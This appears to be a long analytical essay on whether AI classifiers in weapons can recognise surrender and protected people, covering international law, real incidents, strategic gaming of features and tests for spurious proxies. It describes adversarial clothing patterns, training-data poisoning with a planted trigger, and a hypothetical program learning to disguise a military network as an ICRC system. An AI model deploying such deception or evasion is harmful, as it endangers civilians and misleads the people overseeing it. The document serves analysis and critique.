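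Wounded and surrendering soldiers cannot carry a radar transmitter, so the authors propose identifying them by *pose estimation*, which infers a person's posture from an image. Developers would gather ordinary and thermal video, label the people in it, and train a model to sort them into at least two classes. If the model found someone to protect, the weapon would abort the attack or refer the decision to its operator.

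The proposal includes no trained model or accuracy figures, but its example pictures, taken from drone videos on YouTube, show how hard the labelling would be. Some show wounded or dead soldiers, others show soldiers hiding, and one shows a medical unit with a stretcher. According to the proposal, a soldier lying in ambush is not protected, yet from above he may lie as still as an unconscious one. An annotator who doesn't know what happened next may have to guess the label from posture, and a model trained on such labels will learn to reproduce those guesses.

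The choice of videos also matters. Some of the pictures show the moment before a drone dropped its payload. A dataset of such clips would contain people whom drone crews had decided to attack and would tend to omit those they had spared, who might include the people surrendering most clearly.

There is little evidence that machines can recognise surrender in the field. Wood cites claims from 2015 that South Korean sentry systems can demand surrender aloud and recognise several signs of it. Researchers have since worked on recognising actions and poses from drones, and *ATRACT* (2026), on a robotic system to support casualty triage, cites several of their studies. But detecting a pose such as raised arms is not enough to identify surrender, which also depends on what the person is doing and has just done. No published trials from 2025 or 2026 appear to measure how often a system correctly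 detects surrender. Recent arguments for such systems are mainly legal. For example, Nardacci (2026) argues in *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems* that safeguards of this kind may be a way to comply with existing law, not merely a company's policy choice.

### Sparrow's objection

The philosopher Robert Sparrow doubts that better pose recognition would be enough. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015), he grants that a machine might find enemy troops simply, for example by treating every body-sized heat source within half a metre of a firearm's radar reflection as a soldier. But that rule would also select a surprised soldier who has raised his arms with a rifle still on his shoulder, so the machine has to recognise what people are doing too.

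In Sparrow's view, outward signs are not enough to identify surrender, because they vary between countries and types of unit. Someone who surrenders intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control. They also intend the enemy to notice this, and to make it unreasonable to overlook. Sparrow concludes that recognising surrender is fundamentally a matter of recognising intentions, which people are unusually good at and machines are not. Feigned surrender makes the task harder, since its outward signs may be identical to those of real surrender.

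Wood replies that this demands more than the law does. Article 41 protects someone who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so the person surrendering must make that intention clear, and the attacker need not discover what anyone is thinking. If a soldier drops his weapon and raises his hands, a machine can respond to that visible pattern.

The reply is persuasive for such a plain case. It works less well for the tank crew or the white flag, because whether a gesture is clear depends on conventions that both sides share, and a program may recognise only those in its training data. It also does not solve the problem of feigned surrender. A weapon could avoid judging sincerity by holding fire at every sign of surrender, but Sparrow points out that its targets could then raise their hands whenever it appeared and resume fighting when it left.

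This would deprive the attacker of some military advantage without directly endangering protected people. Sparrow also describes an indirect danger. A drone cannot take prisoners, so people who surrendered to one might be entitled to rejoin the fight if no unit came to collect them within a reasonable time. Armies might then suspect every surrender to a drone, which Sparrow thinks would be disastrous.

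There is also disagreement about how reliable the machine must be. Human soldiers sometimes miss a surrender or do not bother to check. Arkin would accept a machine that did as well as actual soldiers, since replacing them with something better would save lives. A stricter standard could require it to do as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort. A still stricter one could require near-perfect recognition, on the grounds that people who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked at all. Sparrow does not choose between these standards, but in 2015 he expected that machines might take years or decades to meet even Arkin's.

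Some restrictions would reduce the need for weapons to recognise surrender. A weapon could require a person's approval before firing, but it would need approval every time, because the dangerous error is to miss a surrender without registering any doubt. It could be limited to attacking people who are firing, since they have clearly not surrendered, but enemy troops would soon learn to stop shooting when it came near. Sparrow also distinguishes weapons by how long they operate independently. If a missile strikes soon after launch, the person who fired it can plausibly take responsibility for checking whether the target has surrendered. That is harder when a weapon circles for hours and picks its own target. The ICRC's concerns about autonomous weapons that target people also include the danger to wounded and surrendering combatants.

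### Why a missing sign proves nothing

A detected sign can be sufficient reason to hold fire. Most protected people display no sign, however, so the absence of one is not a reason to attack. For example, a civilian at home has no emblem and nobody to surrender to, and an unconscious soldier cannot raise his hands.

Suppose an area contains 80 soldiers able to fight and 20 protected people, of whom four show a recognised sign. Let $\pi$ be the share of people who are protected, $s$ the share of protected people who show a sign, and $d$ the share of those signs that the machine detects. If no fighter shows a sign and the machine never reports one that is not there, the chance that a person without a detected sign is protected is

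$$P(\text{protected}\mid\text{no sign detected})=\frac{\pi(1-sd)}{\pi(1-sd)+(1-\pi)}.$$

With $\pi = 0.2$ and $s = 0.2$, a person chosen at random has a 20% chance of being protected. If a machine that detects half the signs finds none on that person, the chance falls to 18.4%. With perfect detection it falls to 16.7%, because 96 of every 100 people show no sign and 16 of those 96 are protected. Even perfect detection barely changes the odds for people without a sign, so an attacker still needs other evidence that a given person is a lawful target.

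In Galliott and Scholz's design, that evidence has to come from the people who order the strike. The veto can only stop attacks, so all else being equal, it can only reduce the number of protected people attacked. But the people who order strikes may come to rely on it and check less carefully. Suppose their checks let through five attacks on protected people in every hundred, and the veto stops one in five of these, leaving four. If less careful checks let through seven, 5.6 remain after the veto, which is more than the original five. Galliott and Scholz warn that operators of more ambitious systems may lose the habit of making moral decisions themselves. A simple veto could have the same effect on a smaller scale.

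Training can build the mistake into the classifier. Suppose developers collect 1,000 pictures of medics, 900 of them wearing an emblem, and 1,000 of other soldiers, none wearing one. A classifier that relies only on the emblem is 95% accurate but labels all 100 unmarked medics as ordinary soldiers. Annotators who labelled people by the emblem, as in the earlier dress example, would hide even these errors. If medics later stopped wearing the emblem for fear of attack, the classifier would label them all as ordinary soldiers.

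Category names can hide the difference between what a classifier detects and a person's legal status. "No emblem found" describes the picture, while "unprotected" is a legal conclusion that the picture does not support. If a developer labels people "unprotected" because no emblem was found, later software may treat that label as permission to fire. People would then have to prove that they are protected, which was Moyes's objection to lists of things that a weapon must not attack.

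Another proposal by Hinck and colleagues avoids this by putting a radio tag in every portable weapon. An attacking system would treat anyone without a tag as protected and hold fire. This would be very difficult in practice, since every manufacturer would have to take part and armies would have to refit all existing weapons. A tag also would not establish status, because a wounded man lying beside his rifle would still give off the same signal as an armed man. Hinck and colleagues suggest learning the difference from movement, citing a system that used tags to detect unusual behaviour among elderly people at home, but a sniper may move as little as a casualty.

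### Three hostages in Shejaiya

On 15 December 2023, Israeli soldiers in the Shejaiya district of Gaza City killed three Israeli hostages, Yotam Haim, Samer Talalka and Alon Shamriz. The men were shirtless, and one was waving a white flag. They were civilians, so their protection did not depend on any gesture. Soldiers decided to fire, and the IDF's *Findings of the Investigation into the Circumstances of the Deaths* (2023) attributes none of those decisions to a machine.

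According to the inquiry, one soldier took the three figures for threats and fired, killing two. The third man fled, and commanders ordered their troops to hold fire. About 15 minutes later, the man called for help in Hebrew and shouted that someone was shooting at him. The battalion commander heard him, repeated the order and told him to come out. When he did, two soldiers who had not heard the order over the noise of a tank shot him dead.

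The inquiry found that the man with the flag stood where the first soldier had a limited view. Soldiers from the unit told Israel National News that the shooter had not seen the flag, and that his briefing allowed him to fire at any suspicious figure in that area. If so, he relied on location and treated the lack of a visible sign as enough reason to fire, a mistake that a classifier trained on emblems could also make.

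The troops' distrust of signs is clearer in the days before the men died. On 10 December, troops found a note reading "Help" in Hebrew at a tunnel exit, beside a Hamas operative's identity card, and took it for bait. The same day, soldiers fighting at a building heard cries of "help" and "hostages" from inside. They had been ambushed this way before, so they suspected another ambush and directed helicopter and tank fire at the building. Footage from a camera on a military dog killed there later proved that the cries were real. On 14 December, a drone filmed signs reading "SOS" and "Help, 3 hostages" about 200 metres from where the men later died. The troops suspected another trap because blue barrels like those often found at booby-trapped sites stood nearby.

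Ynet reported that, after the shooting, the military said militants had spent the previous week trying to lure soldiers by calling "help" in Hebrew. The real cries for help on 10 December came during that week. If soldiers had counted those cries as a trick, a genuine appeal would have given them a reason to disbelieve the next one, and a classifier trained on their reports would have learned the same error.

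In other wars, soldiers who expected deception became less willing to accept surrenders. Jasutis and colleagues report that, after ambushes that began with a false surrender, American troops in Iraq in 2003 became far more willing to shoot soldiers who did not surrender correctly. In Sri Lanka in 2001, the army chief said that fear of such deception meant few soldiers would risk taking Tamil Tiger prisoners.

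The Israeli chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, concluded that the army could have prevented the deaths. The hostages held a white flag and were not moving threateningly, so the soldiers should have confirmed who they were before firing. Halevi also found no malice and said the soldiers had acted rightly to the best of their understanding. The Jerusalem Post reports that the final inquiry found a clear violation of the rules of engagement but led to no immediate punishment.

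Investigators used aerial footage to reconstruct the events. If the flag was visible in it, a program scanning the video live might have warned the troops in time. That would support Galliott and Scholz's case for automatic recognition. But the drone had found the written appeals for help a day earlier, and the troops did not believe them.

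## Disguise and imitation: people who adopt the features on purpose

Fighters can imitate many of the features a classifier uses to recognize protected people. Militants in Gaza, for example, reportedly imitated hostages' cries for help. Civilians can also try to shed features the classifier associates with fighters. A proxy feature that predicted status well in last year's data may therefore stop working because people have learned that someone is watching for it.

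### Perfidy and ruses of war

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by *perfidy*. Perfidy means inviting an adversary to believe that the law protects someone, while intending to betray that belief. The article's examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian.

The same article permits *ruses of war*, which also mislead the enemy, but not about who has legal protection. Its examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. Camouflage is meant to keep the enemy from seeing a soldier, whereas a soldier dressed as a farmer expects the enemy to see him and hold fire because the law protects farmers. That disguise works only while armies obey the law, and each use gives them a reason to trust real farmers less.

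Leaving aside special rules for spies, the protocol treats different disguises as follows.

| What a soldier imitates | When the protocol prohibits the disguise |
|---|---|
| A civilian or a wounded soldier | When the soldier uses it to kill, injure or capture an adversary |
| A Red Cross worker, by displaying the emblem | Always |
| An enemy soldier, by wearing the uniform | During attacks, or to shield, favour, protect or impede military operations |
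| A bush | Never |

In *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese explain the difference between the first two rows. Misusing a protective emblem is a violation even if it deceives nobody, whereas the ban on posing as a civilian mainly concerns disguises that lead to death, injury or capture. A soldier who escapes a surrounded town in a tracksuit and harms nobody has therefore not breached Article 37.

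Article 44(3) separately requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians during an attack or a military operation preparing for one. Where the nature of the fighting makes this impossible, they keep combatant status if they carry their arms openly during each engagement and while the enemy can see them deploying for an attack. A combatant captured while failing to do even this loses prisoner-of-war status but keeps equivalent protections. *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (2023) describes the older requirement to wear a fixed symbol recognisable at a distance, which helped an enemy identify lawful targets.

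A disguise does not change whether its wearer may lawfully be attacked, and one side's perfidy does not release the other from the duty to presume civilian status in case of doubt. But Melzer warns that when fighters do not distinguish themselves from civilians, civilians are more likely to be targeted by mistake, and soldiers are more likely to be attacked by people they cannot tell apart from civilians.

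### Civilian dress in Pokrovsk

In autumn 2025, during the Russian assault on the city of Pokrovsk, Ukrainian officers repeatedly accused Russian soldiers of fighting in civilian clothes. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian soldiers fighting disguised as civilians in Pokrovsk, Ukraine's military says* (2025) quotes a commander codenamed Liutyi, who said the soldiers had instructions to do this. His troops sometimes identified the enemy only after a firefight started, "because civilians will not open fire on our units".

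A few weeks earlier, Espreso had quoted an officer called Lyuty, apparently the same man, who said the disguises made targeting harder because his side could not attack real civilians. Forces News' *Perfidy in Pokrovsk* relays a similar statement from an officer to the *Kyiv Post*. Some of these reports may therefore come from the same witness.

Some of the evidence is recorded. Julian Röpcke, a reporter for the German newspaper *Bild*, posted a video of men near Pokrovsk in black sportswear and trainers, without insignia, which Militarnyi describes in *Russian Troops Use “Goat” Tactic*. A Ukrainian corps told Militarnyi that Russia had also begun using female soldiers who posed as residents and carried ammunition and radio batteries in ordinary bags. The corps said that Russian soldiers called this "letting go of the goat" in intercepted conversations. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Troops Employ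 New Tactics Involving Civilian Disguises on Orikhiv Front* (2026) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence published another intercept on 30 April 2026 to support a similar allegation about a different part of the front.

Almost all of this evidence comes from one side of the war, and neither The Kyiv Independent nor Militarnyi gives a Russian reply or independent confirmation. An army that had shot civilians would have a motive to allege disguise. The video shows what the men wore but not that they were soldiers; that identification comes from Röpcke and the Ukrainian military. The intercepts, if genuine, would be better evidence because they would show what the soldiers intended. However, several Ukrainian units described the same practice over about six months, and it would have an obvious purpose on a front full of drones.

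Article 37 is narrower than the Kyiv Independent's statement that any Russian soldier who changes into civilian clothing commits a war crime. Soldiers who approached in civilian clothes and then killed or wounded Ukrainian troops, as Liutyi's account suggests, would have committed perfidy. Wearing sportswear only to cross the city unseen would not be perfidy, but it would breach Article 44(3) if the soldiers were preparing an attack and did not qualify for its exception.

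Militarnyi adds that Ukrainian drone crews still find and destroy disguised groups, but it does not explain how the crews tell them from residents. From the air, a soldier carrying a bag of batteries might look the same as a resident carrying a bag of potatoes. A soldier who opens fire is much easier to distinguish, but by then the disguise has served its purpose.

### When a feature is worth faking

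*Strategic Classification* (2015), by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, models this kind of contest mathematically. A player called the *Jury* chooses a classifier. The *Contestant* sees it and may change their features, at a cost, to get a better decision. For example, a university applicant might pay for coaching that raises their test score without teaching them anything else.

Let $x$ be a fighter's present features, $x'$ the features after a change, $c(x,x')$ the cost of the change, and $g$ the value to the fighter of no longer being flagged. If the classifier flags $x$ but not $x'$, the fighter gains by changing whenever

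$$g > c(x,x').$$

Suppose that $g$ is 10, that changing clothes costs the fighter 1, and that going without a weapon costs 30 because the fighter could no longer do the job. The fighter will change clothes and keep the weapon. A Jury that expects this should give dress little weight, even if dress was an excellent predictor before anyone adapted. The best rule classifies the most people correctly after they have adapted.

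Features that are easy for a classifier to learn are often easy for people to fake. A network can easily use clothing, for example, but a person can change clothes in a minute. Conduct is usually harder to change. A mortar crew can avoid the conduct the army wants to detect only by not firing the mortar. The crew may still be able to hide the firing, for example under a roof, so conduct is harder to fake than clothing but not always harder to conceal.

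A feature can be hard to fake and still be a poor sign of legal status. Age and sex are easy to see, but they don't show what a person is doing. And although an individual can't easily change them, an armed group can choose whom to send. If drone crews watch women less closely, a commander can send women with the ammunition, as the Ukrainian corps alleges Russia did.

Designers can sometimes make a sign harder to fake. Anyone can paint a red cross, but a digital emblem backed by a cryptographic certificate is much harder to copy. Kwik and Wiese report that the ICRC recently tested such an emblem for computer networks at an exercise run by a NATO cyber defence centre. Kwik and Wiese want the emblem partly because software might learn to imitate protected organisations without anyone telling it to. For example, if attackers tend to spare the ICRC's systems, a program rewarded for reducing attacks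 on a military network could learn to disguise that network as one of them. They present this as a possibility and do not report a case.

Even a Jury that knows all the costs may be unable to find the best rule. Hardt and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard for general cost functions, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP. This remains true if the Jury knows everyone's correct label, and even if it only needs a rule very close to the best. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a similar assumption, no efficient method always finds even a local optimum, meaning a rule that no small change would improve. These are worst-case results, and simple examples can still be easy to solve.

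The model also assumes that people know the rule. Armies keep their classifiers secret, so fighters have to infer the rule from who is attacked. They can roughly infer a rule based on dress, but they do much less well with a score that combines dozens of features.

### Who pays when fighters change clothes

A hypothetical town has 100 fighters and 900 civilians, and 18 of the civilians wear surplus military jackets. At first, ten fighters wear civilian clothes. The people in military dress are 90 fighters and 18 civilians, so the chance that one of them is a fighter is 90/108, or 83%. Among the 892 people in civilian dress, the chance is 10/892, or 1.1%.

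Fighters then notice that drones attack people in military dress, and the number disguised as civilians rises to 80. The chance that someone in civilian dress is a fighter rises to 80/962, or 8.3%. The chance that someone in military dress is a fighter falls to 20/38, or 53%. The other 18 are the civilians in jackets, who dress as they did before. A classifier trained on the old data would still give each of them an 83% probability of being a fighter.

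Suppose the army retrains the classifier on new, correctly labeled data. If dress is the only feature, the rule with the fewest errors stays the same, since 53% is still above half and 8.3% is still below it. The classifier's confidence scores are now accurate, but it misses 80 of the 100 fighters. The army could find them by lowering the threshold below 8.3%, but it would then also flag all 900 civilians.

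Adding a feature is a more tempting solution. Suppose that 64 of the 80 disguised fighters and 44 of the 882 civilians in civilian dress carry heavy bags, and that bags provide no information about people in military dress. Fighters make up 64 of the 108 people in civilian dress with heavy bags, or 59%, so the retrained classifier flags all 108.

| Situation | Fighters found | Civilians flagged | Civilians among those flagged |
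|---|---|---|---|
| 10 disguised, rule based on dress | 90 | 18 | 17% |
| 80 disguised, same rule | 20 | 18 | 47% |
| 80 disguised, rule based on dress or bags | 84 | 62 | 42% |

Retraining restores most of the army's ability to find fighters, but the false alarm rate rises from 2% to 6.9%. The increase comes from the 44 civilians with bags, who became suspects because more fighters disguised themselves as civilians. Before the disguises spread, if the same share of disguised fighters carried bags, only eight of the 52 people in civilian dress with bags would have been fighters, and the classifier would have left all 52 alone. If the army had no other information, the 59% would even pass a "more likely than not" test like Norway's.

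The fighters can respond again by hiding their supplies or sending them in prams. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* treats strategic classification as a case of *performative prediction*, in which a prediction changes the behaviour it predicts. Repeated retraining may never settle on one rule, and a stable rule could still flag many civilians.

### Patterns that mislead detectors

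A tracksuit can deceive a person as well as a machine. Other items look ordinary to people but cause a classifier to make mistakes. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, calls such countermeasures "adversarials". He describes the best-known test, from 2017, in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology printed a plastic turtle that Google's image classifier identified as a rifle with about 90% certainty.

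Patterns on clothing can also do the opposite and hide a person. Kwik cites 2019 work by Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé on printed patches that interfere with surveillance cameras' ability to detect people. The Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), also by Kwik, shows a T-shirt that made its wearer disappear from a detector's output.

These effects do not always carry over to other conditions or systems. The turtle still registered as a rifle when the researchers rotated and flipped it, but the T-shirt worked only while the whole pattern was visible, so a fold, a strap or a turn to the side might end the effect. As with the altered stop signs discussed earlier, a pattern that fools one network may fail against another, because a network trained on other pictures may not have learned the associations that the pattern exploits. None of these tests used a military system.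 A soldier would have trouble checking a pattern in the field, because the output of the enemy's system is hidden and the only visible result is whether the weapon fires.

An opponent who can tamper with the training data can plant a proxy feature of its choice. In one of Kwik's examples, a system learns to classify everyone in sunglasses as a civilian, and the opponent then gives sunglasses to its soldiers. The system's owner may not notice, because the classifier works normally on pictures without the planted feature. If the owner later discovers the trick and retrains the classifier on pictures of recent fighters, the classifier could learn to treat sunglasses as a sign of the enemy. Civilians who wear them could then be mistaken for fighters, like those with heavy bags.

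Even ordinary camouflage can make a detector less accurate. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained on 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, then tested on 303 photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting or special camouflage material. Most of the vehicles were still clearly visible, but the detector had trouble telling similar types apart. Using image-generating models to add artificial camouflage to the training pictures raised the detector's average precision, a standard score out of 100, by 20.1 points for foliage, 14.4 for netting and only 4.4 for the special material.

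Retraining can therefore recover some of the accuracy that detectors lose to camouflage, at least for vehicles. Few civilians drive tanks, so a detector that learns to recognise tanks under branches endangers few of them directly. Retraining is riskier when the targets are people, because learning to associate a patterned shirt with fighters also endangers civilians who wear one.

### Whether wearing or supplying such an item is an attack

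Kwik asks who is responsible if an item causes an opponent's weapon to make a mistake. Those who supply or use the item might have launched an attack of their own, or used a lawful countermeasure against someone else's. The difference matters because whoever launches an attack must verify the target, weigh the expected harm to civilians and take precautions. In Kwik's framework, the answer depends on what the item's users intend or can foresee.

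| Intended effect on the enemy's weapon | Is using the item an attack? |
|---|---|
| It fires at its own side | Yes |
| It fires at civilians | Yes |
| It wastes shots, no matter on what | Yes, if harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| It makes more errors of any kind | Yes, if harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| It fails to detect soldiers | Usually not |

A fictional case in the 2024 Lieber Institute article illustrates the second row. In it, an army hands out turtle figurines to civilians at a market in an occupied town. The occupier's automatic guns classify the figurines as rifles and kill dozens of people on their way home. Kwik concludes that handing out the figurines was itself an attack on civilians, carried out through the enemy's guns, and therefore violated Additional Protocol I. The people carrying the figurines did not know the guns would classify them as rifles, and they remained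 protected civilians.

The Oslo Manual, a 2020 statement of the law by a group of experts, appears to leave the attacker's duties with the weapon's owner when someone foresees but does not intend that their interference will make the weapon indiscriminate. Kwik would instead place those duties on the person who interferes, because even a careful owner may be unable to see the pattern before the weapon fires. He accepts that intent and knowledge are hard to prove after an incident. Investigators would have to infer them from how the item worked, and the weapon's owner may be the only party with the necessary records.

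This approach could allow an army to blame the enemy for a poor classifier. Kwik answers that the owner must still monitor the system and guard against foreseeable and identifiable countermeasures. That duty might not cover a hidden pattern, but an army would struggle to excuse reliance on jackets or bags in the same way, since any commander can foresee that fighters will change clothes and civilians will carry things.

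Soldiers who wear a pattern to avoid detection usually make the weapon less violent, so Kwik does not normally regard this as an attack. If the pattern makes the classifier label them "civilian" or "ICRC personnel", however, wearing it resembles perfidy. Kwik reads Article 37 as referring to the deception of a human, because a machine has no confidence to betray and only executes its program. He finds the case for perfidy stronger if the false label leads a human operator to cancel a strike. Others could reply that the machine acts for its owner, so deceiving it deceives the owner. The soldiers may also not know which label their clothing produces, which would make it hard to show that they intended to feign protection.

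Kwik's scenarios involve civilians who receive such items without knowing what they do. For a civilian who knowingly wears one to avoid being attacked, the closest parallel is drone jamming. Truth Hounds, a Ukrainian organisation that documents war crimes, concludes that volunteers do not take a direct part in hostilities when they jam drones to protect themselves and the civilians they are helping, but would if they jammed drones to help their army's vehicles advance.

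By the same reasoning, a civilian who wears a misleading pattern on the way to buy bread keeps full protection. The pattern only prevents an attack that the law already forbids, and the civilian does not wear it to help one side against the other. Wearing it to guide fighters past an enemy sentry system during an attack would probably meet Melzer's three criteria. A tailor who makes patterned shirts for an armed group would resemble a worker in an ammunition factory, whose participation is only indirect.

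### Civilians who change their dress or habits

Civilians can also adapt by giving up a feature, such as a type of coat. The law does not require them to, since the duty in Article 44(3) applies only to combatants, but they may reasonably prefer changing their clothes to relying on their legal protection. They will give up the feature if they think the added safety outweighs the burden of doing so, which is the same inequality that determines the fighters' choice.

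When most civilians stop wearing military clothing, those who cannot may be worse off. In the town with ten disguised fighters, suppose 15 of the 18 civilians in military jackets replace them, but the other three have no other warm coat. Military dress now belongs to 90 fighters and three civilians. After retraining, the classifier is more accurate overall, but it gives each of the three a 97% probability of being a fighter, up from 83%. An army that attacked only above 90% would previously have left all 18 alone, but it would now attack the three.

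Some people cannot give up certain features without giving up their work. Ahmad Zaidan could perhaps have lowered his SKYNET score by no longer travelling to meet sources, but he would have had to stop reporting on armed groups. A rescue worker cannot avoid hurrying to bombed buildings at night. A fighter may be able to delegate the travel or hide the phone, so a rule based on these habits could select mainly the civilians who cannot change them.

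People can also attract suspicion by trying to avoid it. A resident of Gaza who kept replacing phones for fear of surveillance, or kept moving away from suspected neighbours, would have had one of the features that Yossi Sariel's proposed machine was meant to detect. Someone who does not know a classifier's rule cannot tell whether a change will make them safer.

An army could help civilians by publishing the features its classifier uses, but fighters would read the list too. If the list named jackets and phone habits, fighters would change them and the classifier would become less useful. Announcing that the army attacks people who fire on its troops or lay mines would help fighters much less, because they cannot keep fighting without doing those things.

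## Testing whether a classifier relies on a proxy, and trying to repair it

Suppose an army tests a classifier on 1,000 people whose conduct it knows for certain. Of these, 500 are taking a direct part in hostilities, 475 of them in military dress and 25 in civilian clothes. The other 500 are bystanders, 475 of them in civilian clothes and 25 in military dress. The table compares a classifier that does well when dress matches conduct and badly when it does not with two others, one that uses only dress and one that is equally accurate about everyone.

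| Group | People | Tested classifier | Dress only | Equally accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in military dress | 475 | 98% | 100% | 95% |
| Participants in civilian dress | 25 | 40% | 0% | 95% |
| Bystanders in civilian dress | 475 | 98% | 100% | 95% |
| Bystanders in military dress | 25 | 40% | 0% | 95% |
| Overall accuracy | 1,000 | 95.1% | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy with the four groups weighted equally | | 69% | 50% | 95% |
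| Worst-group accuracy | | 40% | 0% | 95% |

Overall accuracy hardly differs between the three classifiers, because only 50 of the 1,000 people wear misleading dress. The problem is also hard to see in the overall false alarm rate. The tested classifier flags about 5% of all bystanders, but 60% of those in military dress.

### How many people each group needs

Twenty-five people are too few to show that a classifier is safe for a group, even if it makes no mistakes. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that a perfect result still allows at 95% confidence:

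$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If the classifier makes no mistakes on 25 cases, its error rate could still be about 11%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 error-free cases in each group, or about 470 cases if the classifier makes one mistake. Bystanders in military dress make up 2.5% of the people in this example, so an army sampling at random would have to establish the conduct of about 12,000 people to find 300 of them.

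The cases also have to be independent. Three hundred frames of one hunter in a camouflage jacket are closer to one case than to 300. Even if the frames showed 300 different bystanders, a perfect score would be weak evidence about traders wearing surplus jackets in a market if all the bystanders were hunters in woodland. Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups that the testers thought to define.

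### Changing one feature and nothing else

A tester can also edit a picture so that only the suspected proxy changes, then compare the classifier's answers. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turn this into a score. They take pictures that a classifier does not place in category $j$, add the suspected feature $c$, and count how many answers switch to $j$:

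$$S_{c,j}=P\big(f(x^{+c})=j \,\big|\, f(x)\neq j\big),$$

where $x^{+c}$ is the picture with the feature added.

Suppose a tester digitally puts military jackets on 100 bystanders in civilian clothes. If the classifier labeled 98 of them civilians before the edit and only 40 afterwards, at least 58 of the 98 labels switched, for a score of at least 59%. The jackets caused the switches if the editing changed nothing else.

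Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, used a similar test to expose a proxy in ImageNet, the public photograph collection. Many of its training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, probably from carton factories. When the researchers added a similar watermark to ordinary test pictures, the ResNet-50 network's accuracy across all 1,000 classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on real cartons rose by 40 percentage points. The models they tested lost 10.7 points on average. Versions of CLIP, trained on hundreds of millions of pictures or more, lost only about 4 or 5 points, but their accuracy on cartons also rose by 12 to 16 points.

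This method finds only the proxies that a tester tries. Editing can also introduce a second difference, as when the clothing pictures in the artificial-face experiment described earlier had a wider frame than the originals. Some features are hard to change alone. For example, a phone record with different journeys would normally have different contacts too.

A changed answer can also be correct. Melzer accepts a uniform as evidence of a continuous combat function, so dress may reasonably affect a score. The testers have to decide in advance how much, for example by ruling that a jacket alone must never move someone from "civilian" to "fighter".

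### Removing the supposed evidence

If a classifier identifies people planting bombs by what they do with their hands, hiding their hands should make it much less accurate. If accuracy barely changes, the rest of the picture contained enough information for the classifier to identify them. The tests that hid the vehicles in MSTAR radar images used the same reasoning.

In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU without seeing the pictures the questions were about. MMMU is a widely used test that draws heavily on specialist knowledge, and the researchers attribute the result mostly to what the model had learned in its general training.

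They also found that such "blind" tests can miss patterns that a model could learn later. They trained a text-only model on some of a benchmark's questions and answers and scored it on the rest. On VSI-Bench, which tests spatial reasoning from video, this training raised the model's score by 17.9 points. One pattern it could learn was that more than half of the answers to VSI-Bench's counting questions were "2". Before training, the model had scored about 25% on both VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and another benchmark, MMStar. Training added 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions but only 5.4 on MMStar.

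A military developer could do the same by training a separate classifier on dress, place and time alone. If it scored almost as well as the full system, the test data could not show that the full system was using conduct.

However, blanking out part of a picture can introduce a misleading cue. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) discusses pictures in which a handwritten 0 or 1 appears above another object. Erasing the digit leaves a black area that looks more like a 1 than a 0, because a 1 has fewer white pixels. Similarly, a classifier might treat a blanked-out hand as an empty one. As with the radar images, a classifier that does well without the evidence may also still use it when it is visible.

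### Testing in another place or period

A test in a new district can expose unsuspected proxies if they no longer correlate with the label there. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, cite a comparable medical study in which networks trained on data from two hospitals did poorly at a third. In their own experiment, they used X-rays from 1,296 patients with acute breathing failure. They skewed the training data so that patients aged 63 or over were more likely to have heart failure, then tested the network on patients among whom this link did not hold.

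The network scored 0.66, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen patient with the disease above one without it 66% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. The score rose to 0.84 when the researchers first trained the whole network to recognise pneumonia from data without the age skew, then trained only its final layer to recognise heart failure from the skewed data. Both scores are uncertain because there were so few patients, and their 95% confidence intervals (0.54–0.77 and 0.73–0.92) overlap slightly.

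The relationship between features and labels may be the same in a new location. If fighters in both districts wear the same jackets and few civilians do, a classifier that relies on jackets will pass in both. If accuracy falls, the cause could be a proxy or a different camera, season or viewing angle. The result also becomes outdated as people adapt after deployment, so an army would have to repeat the test.

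### What explanation maps miss

Developers often examine a classifier with an *explanation map*, which highlights the parts of a picture that seem to have affected its answer most. A map might show that the classifier responds to a hospital's label on an X-ray instead of the bone. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether users can find a proxy they don't already suspect with such methods.

The researchers planted signals (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background) in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They trained some networks to rely on a signal and others not to, and confirmed the difference with the switching score described above, which was over 85% for the networks that relied on a signal and under 10% for the others. Besides explanation maps, they tested a method that measures how much an answer depends on a concept the user names, and another that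 ranks the training examples by their influence on an answer.

When the researchers knew what to look for and used pictures that contained the planted signal, the maps usually highlighted a tag or stripes but did not reliably reveal the blur. When they used only pictures without the signal, as someone unaware of it might, none of the methods conclusively identified the faulty networks. The maps also highlighted tags in pictures given to networks that did not rely on them.

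In one study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Participants not warned about possible planted signals gave the faulty networks a median of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any type of explanation. The explanations made them somewhat more cautious but did not lead them to reject the networks. Among participants who were warned, only those using the concept method clearly rejected the faulty networks, with a median of 2.

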